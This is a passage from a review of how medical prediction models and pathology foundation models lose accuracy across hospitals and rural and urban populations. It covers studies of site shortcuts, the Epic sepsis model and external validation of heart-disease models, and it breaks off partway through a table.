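Many medical imaging systems now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten such models on 2,000 small images of tissue from five medical centres and five types of cancer. All ten strongly encoded which centre an image came from, partly because laboratories stain tissue differently. A simple classifier using the output of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

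The centre also affected the mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified each image by finding the most similar images in the training data. When this method, using Phikon-v2, gave the wrong cancer type, the closest misleading image came from the same centre as the image being classified more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Later evaluations had similar results. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a comparison of 20 pathology models. None was fully robust, and correcting both the stain colours and the models' outputs did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also finds no model that is robust for every image. Shortcuts did less damage to the models that organised images more by biology than by centre.

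A model may encode the hospital without relying on it. To test for reliance, the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends changing the suspected cue while keeping the medical content the same, and checking whether the prediction changes.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung), which doctors often treat with a chest drain. In the training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, and most patients without a pneumothorax did not. The network's AUC was 0.995 on test images that followed this pattern, but 0.23 on images chosen to reverse it. That is much worse than guessing, because the network usually gave higher risks to patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax than to patients who had a pneumothorax without a drain.

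The network had still learned something about the disease. When Kina and Petersen recalibrated its predictions separately for patients with and without a drain, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, the AUC was 0.73 on both kinds of image. But the test set had only 100 images, and the researchers had built the shortcut into the data. The method also works only if someone records whether each patient has a drain.

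Models can find similar shortcuts in written records. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Without any laboratory results, vital signs or notes, they performed nearly as well as published models that used full records. Much of what a model can predict from a record may therefore reflect what doctors and nurses have already noticed. A small rural hospital with fewer staff to check patients or order tests would record different care activity, even for equally sick patients.

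### Should developers remove the hospital from the data?

Lasko and colleagues doubt that removing site-specific signals would fix the failures they can cause, because doctors use the same kind of information. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and a pathologist asks what led to the biopsy. Almost everything in a medical record depends partly on local practice, so removing every site-specific signal could ruin a model's accuracy.

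The hospital can also be a legitimate guide to risk. A doctor at Mount Sinai should suspect pneumonia more readily than one at a clinic where it is rare. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that scanner and hospital may be related to disease severity or to which patients other doctors refer. A model forced to ignore them may therefore lose real medical information along with the shortcut.

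This defence seems to have a limit, based on Yang and colleagues' argument. A doctor's order for a blood test is legitimate information once it exists, but a model that needs the order cannot warn the doctor until the doctor is already worried. Similarly, a chest drain is a good sign of pneumothorax, but usually in patients whose doctors have already found the pneumothorax.

Removing site signals from images often causes only a small measured loss in performance. In one experiment in the review, researchers altered a pathology model's output to hide the hospital. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that retraining made every pathology model it tested more robust across centres, with comparatively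 little loss in the ability to distinguish tissue classes. These are favourable cases because stain colour has little to do with whether a patient has cancer. Removing every trace of local practice from a health record could reduce performance far more.

Another option is to separate the two kinds of pattern. Lasko and colleagues propose one model that learns how each site's observations relate to the underlying disease, and a second model, shared across sites, that predicts from the disease. They cite a system that read retinal scans to decide which patients needed a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on a new one. The system first mapped the layers of tissue and then decided from that map, and retraining only the mapping step cut the error on the new scanner to 3%. This worked because people could label the tissue layers by hand, which is harder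 to do for the true state of a patient's heart failure using a health record.

Researchers deciding whether to remove site signals could train two versions of a model on the same data, one with the signals and one without, and test both at hospitals absent from that data, including small rural ones. They would need to use only information available before doctors act, and to tune both versions without using the new hospitals' results. If the version without site signals did better, the signals were mainly shortcuts, and if it did worse, they carried context that was useful at other hospitals too. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) reports that methods designed to generalise across sites have so far rarely beaten ordinary training in fair comparisons.

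## What happens when models are moved between rural and urban populations?

Very few researchers have built a model in a rural or urban population and tested it in the other. The clearest test applied a model from New York City in two southern states with more rural residents. Most other studies that compare rural and urban patients used a model built on both groups together, so they don't test what happens when a model is moved from one group to the other.

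### From New York City to South Carolina and Florida

*Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* (Glazer, Lindley and colleagues, 2026) tested a logistic regression that predicts whether a woman will be admitted to hospital or visit an emergency department within 30 days of going home after giving birth. Its 21 predictors include obesity, caesarean delivery, emergency visits during pregnancy, type of insurance and a measure of neighbourhood segregation by race and income. The same group had built the model on births in New York City, where its AUC was 0.69.

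The researchers applied the New York weights to births from 2016 to 2019 in the two states. Neither state recorded depression during pregnancy, and South Carolina did not record the Apgar score (a rating of the newborn's condition), so the researchers left those terms out.

| | South Carolina: all | South Carolina: rural | Florida: all | Florida: rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 183,836 | 25,958 | 696,963 | 22,813 |
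| Returned to hospital | 7.4% | 8.9% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| AUC, unchanged model | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| AUC, weights refitted | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| AUC, refitted with rural residence and driving distance | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Across all births in South Carolina and Florida, the model ranked women by risk about as well as it had in New York. But 86% of the births in South Carolina and 97% in Florida were to women classified as urban, so these results mostly reflect a move from one urban population to another. Only the rural results show how the model did after a move from city to country, and the AUC for rural women was 0.03 lower than for all women in the same state. Each rural group had more than 2,000 returns to hospital, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

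The AUC might be lower for rural women because New York's weights are wrong for them, or because they are harder to rank with these predictors. The second explanation probably accounts for most of the gap, because refitting the weights raised the rural AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. Without refitting, the model also had a lower AUC among women on Medicaid (0.64 in South Carolina and 0.67 in Florida) and among Black women (0.63 and 0.65). The AUC for Black women was already 0.65 in New York. Women within any of these groups may be more alike than women in the whole population, which lowers the AUC even if the weights are right.

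Glazer and colleagues defined "rural" narrowly. They counted micropolitan counties, which are centred on smaller towns, as urban, although these counties are rural under the Office of Management and Budget's definition. The urban group therefore includes some women whom other researchers would call rural.

Glazer and colleagues expected rural residence and driving distance to improve the predictions, but adding them did not change the AUC. This may be because few women lived far from the hospital where they gave birth. The median drive was about 19 minutes in both states, and three quarters of women lived less than half an hour away. The hospital where a woman gave birth also may not be the nearest one with an emergency department.

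A term for rural residence adds the same amount to every rural woman's score and leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC among rural women cannot show whether the term is useful. The term could still improve calibration. The article's main results describe calibration for each state as a whole. In Florida, where 3% of births were to rural women, predictions for these women could be far off without visibly affecting the statewide calibration.

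### Did the New York model predict too many returns or too few?

Glazer and colleagues report that the unchanged model overestimated risk, with calibration slopes of 0.64 in South Carolina and 0.63 in Florida, and that adjusting the intercept corrected most of this. These results are hard to reconcile with other figures in the article.

Of the New York women, 5.7% returned to hospital, compared with more than 7% in both states. A model moved to a population with a higher rate usually predicts too few events, unless the new patients have more risk factors. Women in Florida had more obesity and high blood pressure than those in New York, but fewer were on Medicaid. With each place's average characteristics and an allowance for the spread between women, the published equation gives an average predicted risk of a little under 6% in both places. That matches the observed rate in New York but is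 too low for Florida. The missing predictors cannot explain an overestimate, because both had positive weights, so leaving them out lowers the predictions.

The reported repair is also puzzling. In the usual calibration equation, observed log odds = a + b × score, changing the model's intercept adds the same constant c to every score. The equation then becomes:

observed log odds = (a − b × c) + b × (score + c)

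The slope b is the same as before. If it was 0.63, the predictions were too spread out, and changing the intercept could not fix that. The scores would also have to be multiplied by 0.63.

However, Glazer and colleagues say they regressed the outcome on the predicted probabilities rather than the score, and on that scale an intercept change can alter the slope. Suppose two groups have true risks of 4% and 12%, and a model overstates everyone's odds by a factor of 1.8. It predicts 7.0% and 19.7%. The slope is (12 − 4) / (19.7 − 7.0), or 0.63, on the probability scale, but exactly 1 on the log-odds scale. Dividing all the odds by 1.8, which is an intercept change, makes the slope 1 on both scales.

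So if the model overestimated everyone's odds by a similar factor, changing the intercept could have corrected the reported slope. But the average prediction would then have been well above 7%, and the published equation does not give an average that high. The analysis may have coded a predictor differently from the published equation. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the study is good evidence that the model's ranking of patients by risk held up in the new population, but weak evidence about whether a city model overestimates or underestimates risk elsewhere.

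A new intercept matches the model's average prediction to the state's rate of about 7%, but 9% of rural women returned to hospital. The adjusted model would therefore underestimate rural women's risk unless its predictors account for the difference.

### A German model with opposite errors in town and country

A study of cardiac arrest in Germany shows how good overall calibration can hide this kind of error. The RACA score predicts whether a patient whose heart stops outside hospital will regain a pulse. Ambulance services use it to compare their results with those expected for their patients. In *Spatial heterogeneity in risk-adjusted return of spontaneous circulation*, Lee, Bender and colleagues (2026) refitted the score on a random 80% of 145,780 cases from 2014 to 2023 and tested it on the rest.

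The refitted score looked almost perfectly calibrated overall, with an intercept of −0.02, a slope of 0.97 and an AUC of 0.735. But it overestimated how many patients would regain a pulse in non-urban areas and underestimated how many would in cities, and these errors largely cancelled out in the overall results.

Lee and colleagues then added a predictor with three levels, which were metropolises of at least 500,000 people, smaller cities, and non-urban areas. Compared with similar patients in metropolises, those in non-urban areas had 16% lower odds of regaining a pulse, and those in smaller cities had 6% higher odds. A patient with a 45% chance in a metropolis would have about a 41% chance in a non-urban area. With the new predictor, miscalibration in non-urban areas was no longer detectable, but the AUC changed little, to 0.737. Predictions above 70% were still too high in both metropolises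 and smaller cities.

The error was a conditional shift, because patients with the same recorded circumstances had different chances of regaining a pulse in different places. Bystanders attempted resuscitation in 42% of non-urban cases and 36% of metropolitan ones, and the median response time was only a minute longer in non-urban areas. Yet 42.1% of non-urban patients regained a pulse, compared with 45.1% of metropolitan patients. Lee and colleagues suspect differences in how services dispatch ambulances, coach callers by telephone and organise local volunteers, none of which the score includes.

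The result may not apply to truly rural places, because the registry records only the county for smaller towns and the researchers had to combine towns, suburbs and rural areas into one group. Adding urbanisation makes an individual patient's prediction more accurate, but it is less suitable for judging ambulance services. If non-urban patients do worse because their ambulance service is poorly organised, the adjusted score would lower the standard for that service and make the problem harder to see.

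Lee and colleagues' development data included patients from both cities and non-urban areas, so their study, unlike the New York one, did not move a model from the first setting to the second.

### Why a subgroup difference is not a transfer test

A Chinese study found better performance among rural people. Sakal, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictive Risk Factors for Future Cognitive Impairment Among Chinese Older Adults*, followed 4,047 people aged 60 or over, of whom 337 developed cognitive impairment within three years. A model using only demographic predictors, such as age, sex, education and income, had an AUC of 0.80 for rural residents and 0.74 for urban residents. Three published models that also used cognitive test scores and daily functioning had AUCs of 0.82 for rural residents and 0.78 for urban residents. Cognitive tests alone had an AUC of 0.72 in both groups.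 The study gives no calibration results.

Sakal and colleagues used cross-validation, repeatedly fitting each model on nine tenths of all participants, rural and urban together. They then calculated the AUC separately for rural and urban people in the remaining tenth. They appear to have refitted the three published models in the same way. The results therefore show that rural participants were easier to rank, but not how well a model developed in a Chinese city would perform in a village.

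To measure the effect of moving a model, researchers need to compare it with a local model on the same patients. The AUCs in this table are invented:

| | Tested in the city | Tested in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Built in the city | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Built in the country | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the rural population, the urban model has an AUC of 0.78, which is 0.02 lower than the 0.80 of a model built there, even though it is higher than the urban model's AUC in its own population (0.74). In the urban population, the rural model has an AUC of 0.70, which is 0.04 lower than the urban model's. Neither difference can be calculated from a study like Sakal and colleagues', which reports results only for a single model built on everyone.

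Even the subgroup difference is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. They are only about 0.02 wide, but they measure how much the AUC varied across 200 splits of the same people, not how much it would vary with new people. With only 191 cases of impairment among rural participants and 146 among the others, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.06 for the difference between the two AUCs, which is as large as the difference itself.

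If the difference is real, education might explain part of it. The demographic model had an AUC of 0.79 among people with no formal schooling and 0.73 among those with some. Rural residents of that generation probably had less schooling, so the rural and education results may reflect the same pattern.

### Models built on rural patients

A search, mainly of PubMed, found no model built on a rural population and then tested separately in a city, including among models from China, India, Africa and Australia. Such a test may exist elsewhere in the literature. Researchers in China have built several models specifically for rural people, but the published tests there all used rural populations, whether the models were developed in rural areas or elsewhere.

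Xu and colleagues, for example, tested their hypertension models only in other areas covered by the same rural study. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Risk-Score Model for Type 2 Diabetes*, validated their model internally by splitting 12,849 rural adults at random. *A non-invasive risk score for predicting incident diabetes among rural Chinese people* describes a model built on 4,132 villagers, with an AUC of 0.686. The researchers did not validate it externally because they had no data from a similar study in rural China. Testing it on city residents would also have been useful, but it would have shown how well the model works in cities rather than in other rural areas.

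Tests in the other direction are easier to find, though they usually change the country as well as the setting. Zhou, Li and colleagues built a diabetes score on 5,453 rural Chinese adults aged 30 to 59 (*Development and evaluation of a risk score for type 2 diabetes mellitus*, 2017). In a separate study in Henan province, it had an AUC of 0.723, while imported scores had AUCs between 0.636 and 0.675. The local score could have done better because it was developed on Chinese adults, because those adults were rural, or because of its choice of predictors. Sun, Xu and colleagues applied seven existing models of cardiovascular death, some from the United States and Europe, to 10,338 rural adults in Henan (*Comparison of validation and application on various cardiovascular disease mortality risk prediction*, 2017).

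*Comparison of laboratory-based and non-laboratory-based WHO and GLOBORISK CVD risk scores* applied two international cardiovascular risk scores to a rural cohort in India. For each score, the version that needs blood tests mostly agreed with the version that does not. But the cohort had no data on later heart attacks or strokes, so this agreement does not show whether either version predicted risk accurately.

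The African studies come closer to a rural–urban comparison. Riviello, Letchford and colleagues (2015), in *Improving Decision Making for Massive Transfusions in a Resource Poor Setting*, built a model of survival after massive transfusion at a rural Kenyan hospital, but no test of it in a city was found. Kamau, Kigo and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of an admission risk score for predicting inpatient paediatric mortality*, tested a score developed on 50,249 children at four Ugandan hospitals at two Kenyan hospitals, which they describe as rural and urban. The AUC was 0.73 among 15,606 children in Kenya, compared with 0.76 in Uganda. The Kenyan test had no data on one of the 13 predictors, whether the child could sit or stand.

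Kamau and colleagues report only one AUC for the two hospitals together, although 8.5% of children died at one and 3.3% at the other. About 48% of the pairs behind that AUC compare a child who died at one hospital with a child who survived at the other, so the AUC within either hospital could be noticeably higher or lower. They give no calibration results, though a score calibrated for one of these hospitals could easily be wrong for the other. They have published their data, so separate results for each hospital may be possible without a new study.

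In a second Kenyan study, *Evaluating the performance of a risk assessment score tool*, Chhun, Rothschild and colleagues (2024) tested a score for women's risk of acquiring HIV during pregnancy or after birth. They used it mostly in the same part of western Kenya where it had been developed, yet the AUC was 0.60, down from 0.76. They had to use a simplified version without two laboratory tests, and only 35 women in the analysis had acquired HIV, so the estimate is imprecise. Still, if a score can do this much worse without moving from a rural to an urban population, a similar drop after such a move would not show that the setting was responsible.

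### What American researchers have tested

The United States has far more medical AI research than most countries, but little of it concerns rural patients. Brown and Davis screened 2,601 publications and found 26 studies of AI in rural American health care. Twelve were about data systems and other infrastructure, and 14 were about predictive models. Only one of the 14 included a geographic external validation. It was a 2012 study of models that predict which injured patients will need a massive transfusion.

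Two of the 14 compared performance in rural and urban populations. One model forecast which counties in West Virginia would have rising covid-19 cases, and the other predicted how much health care people with covid-19 would use. Where the differences were statistically significant, the models performed better in urban populations. The Chinese result was the opposite, but these were again subgroup comparisons, and forecasting covid-19 has little in common with predicting cognitive decline. Together, the results give no reason to expect that one kind of population is always easier to predict.

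None of the 26 studies trained, tested or used generative AI in a rural setting. The chatbot experiment by Wang and colleagues is more recent, but it involved no real patients.

The review probably missed some relevant tests. Brown and Davis searched for terms such as "rural health" and relied on researchers to describe their own work as rural, so they could have missed a national validation that reported rural patients in one row of a table. Their search also ended in April 2025, before the New York model's test in the South. Even so, a single geographic validation in 15 years is very little for a population of more than 40 million.

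Half of the 26 studies mentioned too little or unreliable data as an obstacle, and eight mentioned a lack of data science expertise. In *Predicting Length of Stay using machine learning for total joint replacements*, Sridhar, Whitaker and colleagues (2022) wanted an alternative to a national surgical calculator that predicted length of stay poorly, but they had records of only 158 patients from a rural hospital in Montana.

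### Does the direction of the move matter?

No study found so far has moved comparable models both ways between a rural and an urban population. The reasons to expect different results in each direction come from theory, invented examples and hospitals that the researchers did not classify as rural or urban.

Sample size is the simplest reason. Suppose a hospital has 158 patients, like the one in Montana, 20% of them have some event, and a predictor present in 30% of them has no real effect. By chance alone, the predictor's estimated odds ratio could easily be anywhere from 0.43 to 2.3. With 15,800 patients, the range would shrink to between 0.92 and 1.09. A model built on the small sample would therefore include more chance patterns that don't hold in a new setting. The problem comes from the small sample rather than the rural patients, so a rural cohort as large as the Chinese ones would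 largely avoid it.

Models developed in cities might also perform better in new settings because city patients are more varied. A model can learn the risks of rare diseases, severe illness and unusual combinations of conditions only if its development data include them. Inpatient records from rural hospitals that transfer their sickest patients, like those in the sepsis study, contain few such cases. This inference seems reasonable, but nobody has shown that it holds for rural and urban populations.

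City data can also lack the patients that a rural clinic sees most often. *Selecting Treatment Effects Models for Domain Adaptation Using Causal Knowledge* (Kyono, Bica and colleagues, 2021) compared British covid-19 patients from urban and rural areas. The rural patients had a median age of 68, compared with 63 for the urban ones, and 8.1% had chronic heart disease, compared with 3.5%. The researchers also moved models from the urban patients to the rural ones, but those models estimated the benefit of a ventilator and the experiment used simulated outcomes. The study therefore shows a real difference in case mix but not how a prediction model would have performed.

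Results from moves between hospitals are mixed:

- In *Combining mass spectrometry and machine learning models for predicting Klebsiella pneumoniae antimicrobial* *resistance*, researchers built models of antibiotic resistance in Rome, Milan and Catania. The models from Rome did best elsewhere, which the researchers attribute to its larger and more diverse data.
- In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, the model from the hospital with the most patients lost a median of 0.087 in AUC at other hospitals, compared with 0.018 across all pairs of hospitals. A model's loss is measured from its AUC at home, so the largest hospital's model may have lost more partly because it started higher.
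- *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery* describes models moved both ways between two hospitals. The researchers conclude that a hospital with little data can benefit from a larger one's model, but only after someone has checked for differences in how the two hospitals record labour.

Another study, *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, found mild differences in AUC and a moderate loss of calibration when a model was moved from a larger hospital to smaller ones in its network. It did not establish whether moving a model from the smaller hospitals to the larger one would have worked better.

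Differences in testing could make rural models easier to move than urban ones. If a rural clinic has only a patient's age, symptoms and blood pressure, its model will use only those, and a city hospital can supply them all. A city model that needs a blood test may lack the result in a clinic that has to send samples away. However, the rural model might be less accurate in the city hospital than the hospital's own model, because it would not use the results of tests already done there. No direct rural–urban comparison has measured this trade-off.

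Whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk could also depend on the direction of the move and the outcome it predicts. For example, missed diagnoses in rural areas can make a model developed in a city appear to overestimate rural risk, while poorer access to treatment can make it underestimate rural deaths.

A higher AUC after a move can come from case mix alone, so researchers would need to compare each imported model with a local one, as in the invented table above. The South Carolina birth records would be a good place to start. They include 25,958 rural births, 2,318 of them followed by a return to hospital, or about 110 returns for each of the 21 predictors. Researchers could build one model on most of those births and another on an equal number of urban births, then test both on the rural and urban births they had held back. Using equal samples from one state would remove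 the effects of sample size and of differences between states. A third model, built on most of the 157,874 urban births, would show how much the extra data improves an urban model.

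## How much performance is lost when a model moves to another hospital or care setting?

Researchers have rarely moved a model between rural and urban populations, but they have often tested models at new hospitals. Some models performed almost as well there as they had before, while others ranked patients little better than chance. The results also depend on how researchers define the outcome and count the predictions, so a poor result is not always caused by the move.

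### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the health record software that many American hospitals use, and the software includes prediction models, one of which warns staff about sepsis. This model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the software raises an alert if the score passes the hospital's chosen cut-off. Epic developed the first version, a logistic regression, on 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits), according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

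Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model at three sites. In a 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At a cut-off score of 6, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged developed it.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined this result with a later one from Michigan and separate results for nine hospitals in one network. The pooled AUC was 0.65. AUCs at the nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The pooled figure covers more than 900,000 encounters but only two health systems, so it is a poor estimate for the average American hospital.

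### Why Epic's own figure was higher

Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic relied on billing codes, which a University of Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A Michigan researcher quoted in the article did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

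Epic replied that a higher cut-off would suit doctors and nurses better because it would cause fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher cut-off would also have caught fewer than 33% of the sepsis cases, and changing the cut-off does not change the AUC.

The definition of the outcome can greatly affect a model's measured performance, even when the model stays in the same setting. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) examines a later version of Epic's model, trained locally in one health system in the north-eastern United States. The AUC, positive predictive value and warning time all varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

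Another problem is that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score rose once doctors already suspected an infection. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 30 of them before any doctor suspects it. Doctors' antibiotic orders then push another 40 patients over the cut-off. A study would report a sensitivity of 70% if it counted every alert before the official start of sepsis, but 30% if it stopped counting when doctors first acted, which is closer to how much the model helps them.

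The nine hospitals also differed in how common sepsis was. This table lists them from the lowest sepsis rate to the highest:

| Sepsis rate | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

A higher sepsis rate does not lower the AUC by itself, so it more likely reflects how sick a hospital's other patients are. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

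The evidence for this pattern is weak. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUC is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without the two hospitals that had sepsis rates of about 12%.

A similar difference can appear between departments of the same hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), 95.1% of the clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Differences in patient numbers may explain some of that gap, since small associations are easier to detect in large groups. But simple scores with fixed rules also ranked patients less well in departments where their components were weaker predictors, while the machine learning models performed more consistently across departments.

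### A second version, tuned to each hospital

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They compared the systems at whatever cut-off gave 60% sensitivity.

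| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Academic centre | Academic centre | Six academic and community hospitals | Safety-net hospital |
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
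| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

AUCs were lowest at the academic centres and highest at a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who cannot pay. Wong and colleagues think this is because the model is better at detecting infections that patients bring from home than those that start during a long, complicated hospital stay. If so, the model might rank patients better at a small rural hospital that transfers its sickest patients than at a city referral centre. The study does not test this, because its subgroup analysis covers age, sex, race and ethnicity but not rural residence.

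Even with a good AUC, a cut-off chosen at one hospital did not transfer well to another. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. If Emory had used Michigan's cut-off of 14, it would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms. AUC is also a poor guide to the share of alerts that are correct. The model had a higher AUC at MetroHealth than at Oregon but a lower positive predictive value, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

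The 60% sensitivity excludes some patients with sepsis. The model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. At Michigan, that was 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model warned about 60% of the remaining 70%, it warned about only 42% of all cases. At Emory, where the researchers excluded 10%, the figure is 54%. A small hospital that takes longer to process blood samples might have to exclude a larger share of its patients.

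The second version did better than the first, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, at all four health systems. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic had also changed the algorithm and nobody at these sites tested the new version untuned. The results also don't show how much performance a model loses when it moves, because each health system tested a model adjusted to its own earlier patients. This is closer to checking a local model over time than to importing an unchanged one.

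The unit of analysis also makes a large difference. The AUCs in the table use one result per encounter. When Wong and colleagues instead treated every score as a separate prediction of sepsis within four hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within those four hours.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger gap in 31,951 hospital stays. The second version's AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 using every score. That difference is larger than the gap between Epic's figures for the first version and the pooled result, even though both AUCs came from the same model and patients.

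### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues also reviewed tests of Epic's other models:

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC in outside tests | Range across outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
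| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) | – |

The deterioration index, which predicts an emergency transfer to intensive care or death, had an average AUC roughly equal to the one Epic reported. But its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in one study, so a hospital could not rely on getting the average. The intensive care model performed almost as well as Epic reported in its only outside test, on 63,775 patients at the Mayo Clinic.

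Some of the lowest figures come from unusual groups of patients. The readmission model's AUC of 0.51 was measured in 467 people receiving antibiotics through a drip at home. At a general hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, the same model reached 0.69, only 0.04 below the figure Epic reported for its own site.

Case mix probably also explains part of the loss for the model that predicts death. Its AUC was 0.82 among 215,731 people aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two much smaller studies of people with cancer, whose risk of death varies less. The pooled AUC of 0.76 is close to the unweighted average of the three, although the first study had about 100 times as many patients as the other two together.

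The same cut-off also performed differently in two of these groups. At a score of 45, the model flagged 63% of the people with advanced cancer who died and 23% of the older adults who died. Its specificity was 70% in the cancer group and 98% in the older adults.

Most of the studies did not report calibration, so hospitals know much more about how well Epic's models rank patients than about whether the predicted risks are right. The averages may also be too favourable, because Patel and colleagues left out papers that gave no AUC and researchers may be less likely to publish poor results.

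### Testing 104 heart disease models

Reviews like this depend on what other researchers chose to test, but Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) ran their own tests in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*. They applied 104 published models, unchanged, to patients from clinical trials, which gave 158 external validations. Some models predicted heart disease in healthy people, and others predicted outcomes for patients with heart failure or an acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack. The researchers started with 674 models but could not test most of them, usually because the trials had not recorded the predictors the models needed.

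The median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original studies to 0.64 in the trials. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the median advantage over guessing fell by about half.

Trials tend to recruit patients who are similar to each other, which lowers the AUC even if a model is correct. Gulati and colleagues therefore calculated the AUC each model would have had in the trial if all its predicted risks had been right. The drop from the original AUC to this expected AUC comes from case mix, and any further drop comes from errors in the model. They also asked clinical experts to judge how closely each trial's patients resembled those in the original study.

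| Median values | Original AUC | Expected AUC in the trial | Actual AUC in the trial | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar patients (57 tests) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Less similar patients (101 tests) | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| All 158 tests | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Gulati and colleagues attribute about half the overall loss to case mix. The medians in the table suggest two thirds (0.08 of 0.12), but they don't all cover the same tests, because the original AUC was missing for 47 of the 158 tests.

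Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite the same medians but attribute only about one third of the drop to case mix. They seem to have swapped the shares due to case mix and to the models' own error. They count the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 as case mix, but by Gulati and colleagues' method it is model error.

The median AUC of the models for acute coronary syndromes fell from 0.76 to 0.70. The difference in case mix alone was expected to lower it to 0.71, so case mix explained almost all of the loss.

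Calibration was poor even when the patients were similar. The typical prediction was off by about half the average risk, or about 5 percentage points in a group where 10% of patients had the event.

### When a model is worse than no model

Gulati and colleagues also asked whether the models would lead to better decisions than treating everyone or treating no one. They called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of the better of these two policies.

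Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack, and doctors want to treat anyone whose risk is at least 5%. That cut-off implies that missing one heart attack is as bad as treating 19 people unnecessarily. If a model spares 330 people unnecessary treatment but misses 20 of the heart attacks, those misses are as bad as 380 unnecessary treatments, more than the 330 it avoids. The doctors would do better to treat everyone.

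For the 132 validations with enough data, the result depended strongly on the cut-off:

| Cut-off for treatment | Validations in which the model was harmful |
|---|---|
| Half the average risk | 55% |
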